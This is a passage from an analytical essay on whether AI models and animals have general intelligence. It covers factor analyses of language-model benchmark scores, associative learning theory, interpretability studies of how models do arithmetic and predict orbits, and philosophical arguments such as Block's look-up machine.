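Two such tests will have about 25 habits in common, because half of the habits in the first test will also be in the second. The rest of each score comes from habits that the other test doesn't use. Since all the habits vary equally from dog to dog, the correlation is the number of shared habits divided by the number in each test:

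25 / 50 = 0.5.

The correlations between three tests of this kind would be about 0.5, and their first component would account for about 67% of the variance. If each test drew on only a fifth of the pool, the correlations would be about 0.2 and the first component would account for about 47%. Dogs with only a collection of unrelated habits would therefore produce the first two rows of the table of correlations.

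A dog with many of the habits will tend to do well on every test, so the number of habits it has is a useful summary. But the good scores are caused by the habits themselves, not by their number. A collection of tricks can therefore produce a common factor, as long as some of the tricks help on more than one test. If each trick helped on only one test, and dogs acquired each trick independently of the others, the correlations between tests would be zero.

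Looking at which tests correlate most does not distinguish Thomson's pool from a real general ability, because both explanations predict the same pattern. Flaim and Blaisdell report that in people, more complex tests of associative learning are more strongly related to g. A general ability would explain this if complex tests demanded more of it. In Thomson's model, complex tests draw on more of the pool, and two tests that draw on fractions p and q of it correlate at √(pq). A test that uses half of the pool will therefore correlate at about 0.32 with one that uses a fifth, and at about 0.63 with one that uses four-fifths.

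Other accounts also don't require a single underlying ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, mentions mutualism, the idea that initially separate abilities help each other develop. For example, a dog that learns to pay attention to people may then learn more when they show it where food is. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a capacity that causes the pattern.

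### General factors in language models

To look for a common factor in AI, researchers treat each language model as one individual and each benchmark as one test. Ilić and Gignac downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were small variations on one another, so the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared these models on 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

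Every correlation between test scores was positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors below it, but that model failed. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, and a model does not get tired or bored, so the scores were extremely reliable. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those in a full human battery. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The three composites of knowledge questions were almost the same test, correlating with one another at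 0.98 or more.

Later studies have found similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the average correlation was 0.56. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. It treats this as strong evidence of a "general capability" factor, but also as a weakness of current testing, because so many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

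Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term that leaves open whether the factor is intelligence. Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence in AI as requiring success on new tasks. A model that was trained on the material may instead be showing achievement, meaning what it has learned rather than how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

Correlations between benchmark scores cannot by themselves show that AI models have general intelligence, because other causes, such as contamination, could also produce a common factor. If some developers' training data included the questions and answers from many benchmarks, and other developers' data included few, the first group's models would do better on all the tests.

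Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Researchers can use it to compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests, and to track progress after the easier benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. But the method assumes that one number can describe each model, so a smooth rise in the index is not evidence that a single ability is rising. A better test of that assumption is how accurately the number predicts a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation, especially one unlike the rest.

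### Why some models do better at everything

Differences in size and training would produce a common factor among language models whatever was inside them. Some models have hundreds of times as many weights as others, learned from much more text, or received much more later training. Suppose that models learn only separate tricks, each useful in just one subject. A large model trained on a great deal of text might learn 80% of the tricks in each of history, algebra and programming, while a small model learned 40%. Across many such models, scores in the three subjects would correlate almost perfectly. Thomson's tests had to share some habits to correlate, but these subjects would correlate only because some models had more training than others.

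The same could happen with dogs. If some owners give a lesson every day and others give one a month, dogs that sit reliably will also tend to stay and beg reliably.

Ilić and Gignac examined one of these differences, the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights). It correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the differences in factor scores. A rough calculation, using the formula that allowed for keenness in dogs, suggests that comparing models of equal size would lower the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.67, so size alone explains little of the pattern. However, the relationship was not a straight line, since scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after that. The number of parameters also doesn't reflect how much text a model learned from or how good the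 text was.

To examine the effect of time, Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so he subtracted from each score the amount that a steady trend would predict for the model's release date. This reduced the component's share to 77%.

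The remaining 77% still can't be attributed to a general ability. Companies release large and small models in the same month, so removing the effect of the date leaves much of the effect of size and spending. Krakauer himself notes that models learn from overlapping text and that laboratories try to raise their models' scores on known benchmarks. He contrasts this with human testing, where nobody designs each generation to score higher than the last.

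Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, and a test on which every model gets nearly full marks can't show much correlation with anything.

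Another of his findings is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. After removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he read this as a sign of specialisation hidden by the factor. But removing the factor here is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others, so the remainders have to correlate negatively on average. With five tests that count equally, arithmetic alone makes the average correlation −1/4. The pairs that remained positive, advanced mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with programming, may still be informative.

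Researchers could test whether something other than resources connects the scores by training many models of the same size, with the same amount of text and computing, but varying the subjects the text covers. If extra practice in programming also raised scores in law, the two would have something in common besides the budget. If it raised only the programming scores, the correlation among commercial models would probably reflect how much their developers had spent.

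### Differences between individuals

A common factor describes how individuals differ, so 600 identical copies of one language model, tested under identical conditions, would show no common factor, however general the model was.

The test scores of 600 look-up tables of different sizes, each storing answers in every subject, would show a very strong common factor, even though no table could answer a question it didn't contain.

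Factor scores are relative too. Krakauer puts models on a scale where Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of his 19, scores 0 and o1-preview scores 100. GPT-4's score of 58 places it a little over halfway between those two, but doesn't mean it has 58% of some general ability. Adding a much stronger model to the group would lower GPT-4's score without any change in its abilities.

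## Examining how the performance is produced

Two systems can get the same score through different processes, and the process determines where each will fail. A table of memorised sums fails on every sum it doesn't contain, while a general method of adding still works. A program could also add by combining hundreds of partial rules, such as "two odd numbers have an even sum". It would fail on scattered sums where those rules gave the right answer too little support.

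Researchers who have a language model's weights can record every value the network computes, and change any of them to see how this affects the answer. Nobody can do this with a dog's brain, so researchers test theories of animal learning mainly by whether they predict what an animal will learn and which mistakes it will make.

### A formula for learning by association

The best-known theory of associative learning is a formula that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Each cue has a strength V, which reflects how strongly the animal expects food when the cue appears. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

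ΔV = α × (λ − total V).

Here λ is 1 if food came and 0 if it didn't, "total V" is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, which the original formula splits into two rates. The part in brackets is the animal's error, the difference between what happened and what it expected.

Suppose a dog gets food after each hand signal and α is 0.3. The signal's strength starts at 0 and rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 over four trials, with smaller gains as the food becomes less surprising. If the food then stops, the strength falls to 0.53 and 0.37 over the next two trials, a decline called extinction.

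The formula also predicts that an animal will learn almost nothing about a new cue presented together with one it already knows, an effect psychologists call blocking. After ten rewarded trials, the hand signal has a strength of 0.97. If the owner then starts saying "sit" at the same moment as the signal, the food is hardly a surprise, so there is almost no error left to learn from. With equal learning rates, the word's strength will never rise above about 0.014, however often the owner repeats it. Trainers who say the word a full second before moving the hand avoid presenting the two cues together.

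If the word and the gesture are both new, they share the available strength in proportion to their learning rates. With rates of 0.4 for the gesture and 0.1 for the word, the gesture ends at 0.8 and the word at 0.2. That would explain why dogs trained with both often obey the gesture alone but not the word alone.

The theory has known gaps. For example, it treats extinction as the loss of what the animal learned, but an extinguished response often returns after a rest.

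### Simple learning and narrow results

Psychologists often try to rule out association before they credit an animal with intelligence. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, describes research on animal insight as mainly a search for problem-solving that associative learning can't explain. Shupe doubts that even a successful search would reveal much about human insight, which psychologists identify largely by people's reports of an "aha" feeling. Animals can't give such reports, so researchers look for sudden solutions instead, but Epstein's pigeons produced sudden solutions from skills they had been taught separately.

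Calling a performance "merely associative" can mean that the animal learned it by a simple process or that what it learned is narrow. The first claim does not imply the second, although people often conflate them.

The psychologist Edward Wasserman and his colleagues tested how much a simple process can achieve. They showed pigeons patterns such as concentric rings, or lines of different widths and angles. The birds sorted each pattern into a category by pecking one of two buttons, and correct choices earned food. The patterns did not repeat, so the birds could not succeed by memorising them. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 95% on an easier task, and from 55% to 68% on a harder one. In *The Pigeon as a Machine* (2023), Brandon Turner and Wasserman reported that a simple computer model could also learn these categories by linking patterns with responses and correcting its errors. They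 compared this process with the way AI systems learn.

The resemblance is mathematical. If the penalty for a wrong expectation is ½(λ − total V)², its slope with respect to the strength of any cue present is −(λ − total V). A step of size α down this slope changes that cue's strength by α(λ − total V), which is Rescorla and Wagner's formula. Developers train neural networks by the same principle, except that the adjustments pass back through many layers and reach billions of weights.

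What such a process can learn depends heavily on what the learner can represent. Suppose food follows the word alone and the hand signal alone, but never the two together. Each cue then needs a strength of 1, yet their sum must be 0, which is impossible. If the animal also treats "word and signal together" as a separate cue, the same learning rule can solve the problem by giving that cue a strength of −2.

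A bird that learns to sort rings by association may have learned nothing else. To find out how general its ability is, an investigator has to examine what it learned as well as how it learned it. The complaint that a language model only learns to predict the next word likewise describes its pretraining but does not establish what the pretraining produced.

### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

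Arithmetic is a good task for studying what training has produced, because a network could do it by memory, partial rules or an exact method, and researchers know what each would look like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four openly available language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. Their main results come from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which receives each number up to 1,000 as a single unit.

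To find which parts of the network helped produce the answer, the researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, "21 + 17 =", and recorded its internal values. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's values with those recorded from the first problem. If the correct answer, 158, became less likely, or the first problem's answer, 38, became more likely, that component was helping to produce the answer.

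A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the operation to the final position. Components called multilayer perceptrons in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position. When the researchers kept only the parts they had identified and replaced all other values with averages, the model retained 96% of its performance. They measured performance by comparing the model's score for the correct answer with its highest score for any answer.

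A multilayer perceptron consists of thousands of units called neurons. When a neuron is active, it raises the scores of some possible outputs and lowers others. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total there, were enough to do the arithmetic. One of them was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. It couldn't solve 226 − 68 by itself, because it raised the scores of about 30 wrong answers along with the right one, 158. Other neurons responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers.

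Nikankin and colleagues call these partial rules heuristics. Each adds a little to the scores of the answers it fits, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. In the simplified example below, the first rule comes from the real neuron and the other two are invented. Each rule adds one point.

| Rule | 148 | 152 | 158 | 159 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
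| The answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule can apply without the full answer. For 226 − 68, the last digits are enough to show that the answer ends in 8, and the rough sizes of the numbers place it between 150 and 180. But if the neuron for "ends in 8" stayed inactive, 152 and 158 would score equally.

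The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which that type applied, and fell less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because several types usually support the same answer. Switching off neurons from many of the types relevant to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more.

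They also examined the model's mistakes and found that, on average, slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right. They had expected to find too few rules applying to the problems it got wrong. On those problems, the rules gave the correct answer a little less total support because some neurons failed to respond when they should have or responded too weakly. Adding more rules of the same quality might therefore not fix the errors.

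Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use something between a memorised table and a robust algorithm. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and that a model which receives numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Networks that learn an exact method

Some small networks do learn an exact method. Researchers have trained them on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can solve such problems by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. Nine hours is 270° and five hours is 150°, which makes 420°, the same position as 60°, or two o'clock. The calculation can use the identity

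cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b,

which holds for every pair of angles, so the method works for sums the network never met in training. These networks learned it by the ordinary procedure of small adjustments that reduce error, which makes them a clear case of a simple process with a result that is general within its subject.

Test scores can hide how a network produces its answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues in which a network had formed a general method but still did badly on new sums because memorised answers interfered with it. Performance improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Other researchers have found networks that use more than one method at once.

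In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock method in language models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, 27 and 37 share a position. When the researchers replaced the models' internal values with values calculated from this description, the models could still add.

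In GPT-J, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, the middle layers seem to combine the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. But the researchers could not find the step that does the combining. GPT-J also answered only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 correctly, so even if it uses the clock method, it doesn't use it reliably.

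The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a heuristic, but it could also be detecting one position on the circle of 10. The remaining dispute is whether such neurons are part of a single calculation or are separate rules that happen to agree. Both studies used only numbers that the models received as single units, so neither shows how the models would handle longer numbers.

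*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the answer. Another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. An evaluator therefore can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

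### Planets and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to many other things. As a test of generality, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

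They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then gave the network some further training to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces.

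The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense, and three did not include distance at all. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

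Like Morgan's throws off the other wall, this test uses a new task to show what an earlier success depended on, without looking inside the network. The network seems to have learned ways of continuing orbits that didn't help it calculate forces.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game. Networks trained only on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones. But when the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, its board often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal next moves. The network had apparently kept enough information to move legally, but not always the whole position.

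The Othello networks' knowledge of the game was incomplete, but it was useful for more than choosing moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of the networks to judge which player had more pieces on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design without the earlier training.

The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked it to estimate the remaining force values. Most of the estimates were poor. The instructions didn't say that the values were forces, so a model could have known Newton's law without recognising that it applied. Telling the models what the values were would distinguish this explanation from not knowing the law.

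### Why the orbit network missed Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate units, much as a language model divides text, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the network as two random words. The network never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances well enough to find the law.

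Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. They then varied how many earlier positions it could use. To see what it had learned, they used probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal values. In the table, 1 means that a probe's estimates were perfect.

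| Earlier positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it seemed to calculate the force. There is a mathematical reason for this. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

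Two positions cover too little of the orbit for a network to fit the ellipse easily, but the network can predict the next position if it computes the acceleration, which depends on the force.

The network with 100 positions made the more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. Anyone choosing by score would have picked the network that used Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues expect Newton's method to work better in situations unlike those in training, but they present this as speculation. Their simulations also used a single sun of fixed strength, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. A good next test would add a second sun, because the planet's path would no longer be a simple ellipse.

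The ellipse method is compact and exact but applies only to orbits of one kind, so it also shows that a narrow ability need not be a jumble of rules.

### Whether many heuristics can amount to a general method

A method made of many narrow parts can still be general. The school method of adding uses a table of 100 memorised sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. Each memorised sum is as narrow as any neuron in Llama 3, yet the method can add numbers of any length because the carrying rule connects the sums. Some people therefore conclude too quickly from the arithmetic research that language models, which add using many heuristics instead of one algorithm, have no general ability to add.

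People also use heuristics in mental arithmetic. Someone checking a restaurant bill may round the prices, notice that the last digit must be 5, and reject a total that looks too large. Lindsey and colleagues found similar heuristics in Claude. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's method can't be general if it differs from the human one. They think a method should be judged by whether it is robust and works for new cases.

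A second reason for caution is that the same heuristics can serve several kinds of task. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations in three forms: symbols, word problems and Python code. A small group of neurons was important in all three forms, and these neurons usually followed the same type of heuristic in each.

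When a model solved a calculation in one form but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' values from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. They concluded that the failures came from the state of the shared neurons rather than from separate machinery for each form.

The figure makes the repairs look like stronger evidence than they are. The neurons were in the later layers, where the answer can already be read from the network's internal values, so the copying may have just transferred the answer. The copying does show that an answer produced in one form can be used in another, which would not be expected if the model had a separate trick for each form.

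Shared heuristics still don't show that a model can add numbers of any length, which requires a mechanism equivalent to carrying.

### Looking for the carried digit

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for arithmetic carrying in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published versions from successive training stages. Probes could detect from the model's internal values whether a column was about to receive a carried 1, about as easily before the reinforcement-learning stage as after it.

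Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the model. For example, 2,413 + 3,254 = 5,667, but if the model added an extra 1 in the tens column, it should answer 5,677, with the other digits unchanged. A method that learns which internal values to swap produced the expected answer in only 1 of 64 problems for the model after supervised fine-tuning, and in 8 of 64 after all the training. Simpler activation patching never produced it. The model contained information about the carry, but Dalton could not show that the model used it to add.

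The failure may mean that the model spreads the carry over many places, that Dalton intervened in the wrong places, or that the model does not carry at all. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' work on planets, because reading a force from a network with a probe does not show that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

Part of the process may take place in the text a model writes. When the fully trained Olmo wrote out its steps before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on problems it completed both with and without them. Its written steps also helped versions from earlier stages more than their own did. Dalton prevented the model from using sentences about carrying, and this changed its later predictions more than blocking other sentences did. A model with only heuristics for small sums could in principle add long numbers by writing down each carry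 and reading it back, as a child does on paper.

But models that depended more on the written steps did not always give better answers. The middle-stage version was also sensitive to sentences about carrying, without a comparable gain in accuracy. The fully trained model often failed to finish six-digit problems.

### The limits of the evidence for large models

These studies examined arithmetic, planets and a board game, mostly in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Dalton knew of no study that had established that a reasoning model contains a conventional algorithm, meaning a procedure a programmer could write out. Dalton regards Anthropic's tracing as suggestive. Most outside researchers can't repeat such experiments on the leading models, because the companies don't release the weights. Vafa and colleagues could not give the three commercial models the extra training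 that their main test required.

Access to the weights would not solve every problem. Nikankin and colleagues, like Naganna and colleagues, searched for the important neurons using problems that the model already solved. That is a sensible way to find out how the model succeeds, but a mechanism that accounts for 96% of performance on those problems may account for much less on harder ones. Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out others, since a network can contain both a general method and memorised answers.

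Researchers also need to know what to look for. When a network adds numbers, they can list every carry in advance and check whether the network represents it. Nobody has a comparable list of the correct intermediate steps in writing a legal argument or planning an experiment, so researchers have no agreed set of steps to probe for in those tasks.

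## Whether enough separate skills add up to general ability

Even if researchers finished the work they have begun on arithmetic, identified every mechanism in a language model, and found that each one served only a narrow kind of task, people would still disagree about whether the model had general ability. Some would say that a large collection of narrow skills only looks like general ability from outside, while others would say that general ability has never been more than such a collection, in people or in machines.

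### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that good performance cannot guarantee intelligence. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a hypothetical machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. Block was attacking the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

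The machine's programmers start with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is finite because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second party's replies are all sensible, perhaps choosing the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

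The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is good at chess.

Block thinks that if people built a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, so an AI system's intelligence need not belong to its programmers. He objects to the look-up machine because somebody worked out each reply in advance. A language model is harder to classify by this standard, because nobody wrote its replies, but it learned to produce them from text that people wrote.

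Block concludes that two systems could respond identically in every possible conversation and only one be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses. He doesn't think an intelligent system must work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but think by different mechanisms, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out one kind of process, and he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing is needed for intelligence.

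*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A question about this morning's news might not expose the machine, even though its programmers recorded every reply earlier. Block had already pointed out that they could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

Even if Block is right, he has not shown that a collection of skills can't amount to general ability, because his machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", hardly has any skills. Each entry in its table applies to only one conversation up to one point, whereas a dog uses its response to "sit" on many occasions. Anyone who compares a language model to Blockhead also has to show that the model looks up its replies. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats whether a model does this as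 a separate question from whether a system that did so could understand language, and as a more basic one.

### How large the table would have to be

Block gives a rough estimate of the table's size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

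The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation a physically possible table could cover. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. If the table needs only one bit of storage for each conversation, the longest it can cover, in seconds, is

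t = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7.

| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| A sphere the size of the universe, packed far more densely than is realistic | 36.6 seconds |
| The largest store that signals can cross in time to reply, packed as densely | about 27 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A sphere ten times as wide as the universe would have a thousand times the volume, but the conversations in a complete table stored there could be only 0.6 seconds longer. By the same formula, a language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 trillion bits of storage, enough for a complete table of conversations lasting 2.4 seconds, or about eight words. If the model can discuss whatever a judge raises for several pages, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

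Block answers that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would allow unlimited storage in a small space. Programmers could also save memory by limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or by combining a smaller table with programming tricks like those in an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. Block concedes that these methods only postpone the explosion in size.

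The logical possibility of a machine that answers from a complete table matters to a philosopher defining intelligence, but not to someone judging an actual machine. If a complete table could not fit in the machine, the machine cannot be using one, and its sensible replies must have some other explanation. Shieber goes further and concludes that memorising machines are no objection to treating the Turing test as sufficient evidence of intelligence.

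Shieber had set out the reasoning in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), which proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Block had already criticised a condition of this kind as an arbitrary patch, and pointed out that people's minds might fail it too. Shieber replies that the condition isn't arbitrary, because people are troubled by the look-up machine's having memorised its answers, and the limit on storage excludes exactly that. He also offers the condition as sufficient for intelligence, not necessary, so people could fail it and still be intelligent.

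No finite number of good answers proves that a machine could answer everything. Shieber therefore compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure in computer science in which one party asks unpredictable questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. A machine with good replies to 90% of questions would get through 50 random ones only about once in 200 attempts. This reasoning works only if the questions are unpredictable, because a model with a partial table of stored answers has a much better chance of passing a familiar set of exam questions.

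Passing such a test within limited memory also doesn't show how the machine does it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the view that only concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning could explain how a compact program passed. He finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to say whether it settles which systems are intelligent or conscious. As a counterexample, Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It would need no table of conversations, but he thinks it arguably would not be intelligent.

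The model that subtracted 68 from 226 used many partial rules rather than a complete table or an exact method. *Representation in large language models* also cites Henighan and colleagues (2023), who showed that large networks can store several individual training examples in the same units. So a model that succeeds widely within limited memory must have something better than a complete table, but that may be a mixture of partial rules and memorised examples, not one general method.

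### Intelligence without a single general ability

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that looking for one general method was a mistake. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent detects that the tower needs another block and activates others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky compared the mind to a box made of six boards, which can hold a mouse although no single board can.

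A box can hold a mouse although none of its six boards can do so alone, and a mind could likewise be general even if all its parts are narrow. But the boards have to be joined, so the comparison doesn't show that any collection of skills will do. Minsky stressed organisation, and held that children's thinking develops partly through new ways of managing what they already know, an idea he named after his colleague Seymour Papert. A young child may judge that a tall, thin glass holds more water than a short, wide one because the water reaches higher. An older child still notices the height but has learned when to disregard it.

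On this account, a dog with 3,000 tricks is not necessarily more general than a dog with three. To be more general, it would also need a way to choose a trick for a situation it hadn't been trained for, and to notice when the trick had failed. Epstein's pigeons had very little of this ability, and one kept pecking at a door that was already open. As skills accumulate, they can soon be combined in more ways than any learner could practise, so how well a system manages its skills may matter more than how many it has.

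The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the idea of general intelligence meaningless. In an exchange with Aaronson about whether larger versions of GPT-3 would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), he says that most descriptions of AGI are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or attribute to it an almost magical power to solve any problem. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to produce better and better gadgets rather than one machine that can do everything.

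Pinker exempts the common factor g from this criticism because it is a statistical summary. He compares it to horsepower, which is useful for describing cars but does not explain how they move.

His definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they add up an agent's success across environments, and he sees no reason to. His objection works well against claims that a machine could solve every problem, but less well against the modest claim that practice at one thing makes a learner better at many others. Harlow's monkeys faced 344 pairs of objects, and experience with the early pairs helped them with the later ones. An investigator can measure how far this kind of help extends without deciding whether the pairs count as one environment or 344.

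### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people, the usual example of general intelligence, are not a good one. The group includes Yann LeCun, a leading neural network researcher. They argue that evolution made people good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think of themselves as general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computer programs beat him easily.

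Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. A universally intelligent agent would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk instead claim that human brains could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data.

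Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can do neither. Even if a brain could in principle carry out any computation, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The fraction is tiny, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds. A panel of ten switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. If a rule determines whether a lamp is on or off for each setting, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise close to 1,024 separate answers. No learner could work out the remaining answers from a few examples, so failing to learn such rules quickly is not a weakness specific to humans.

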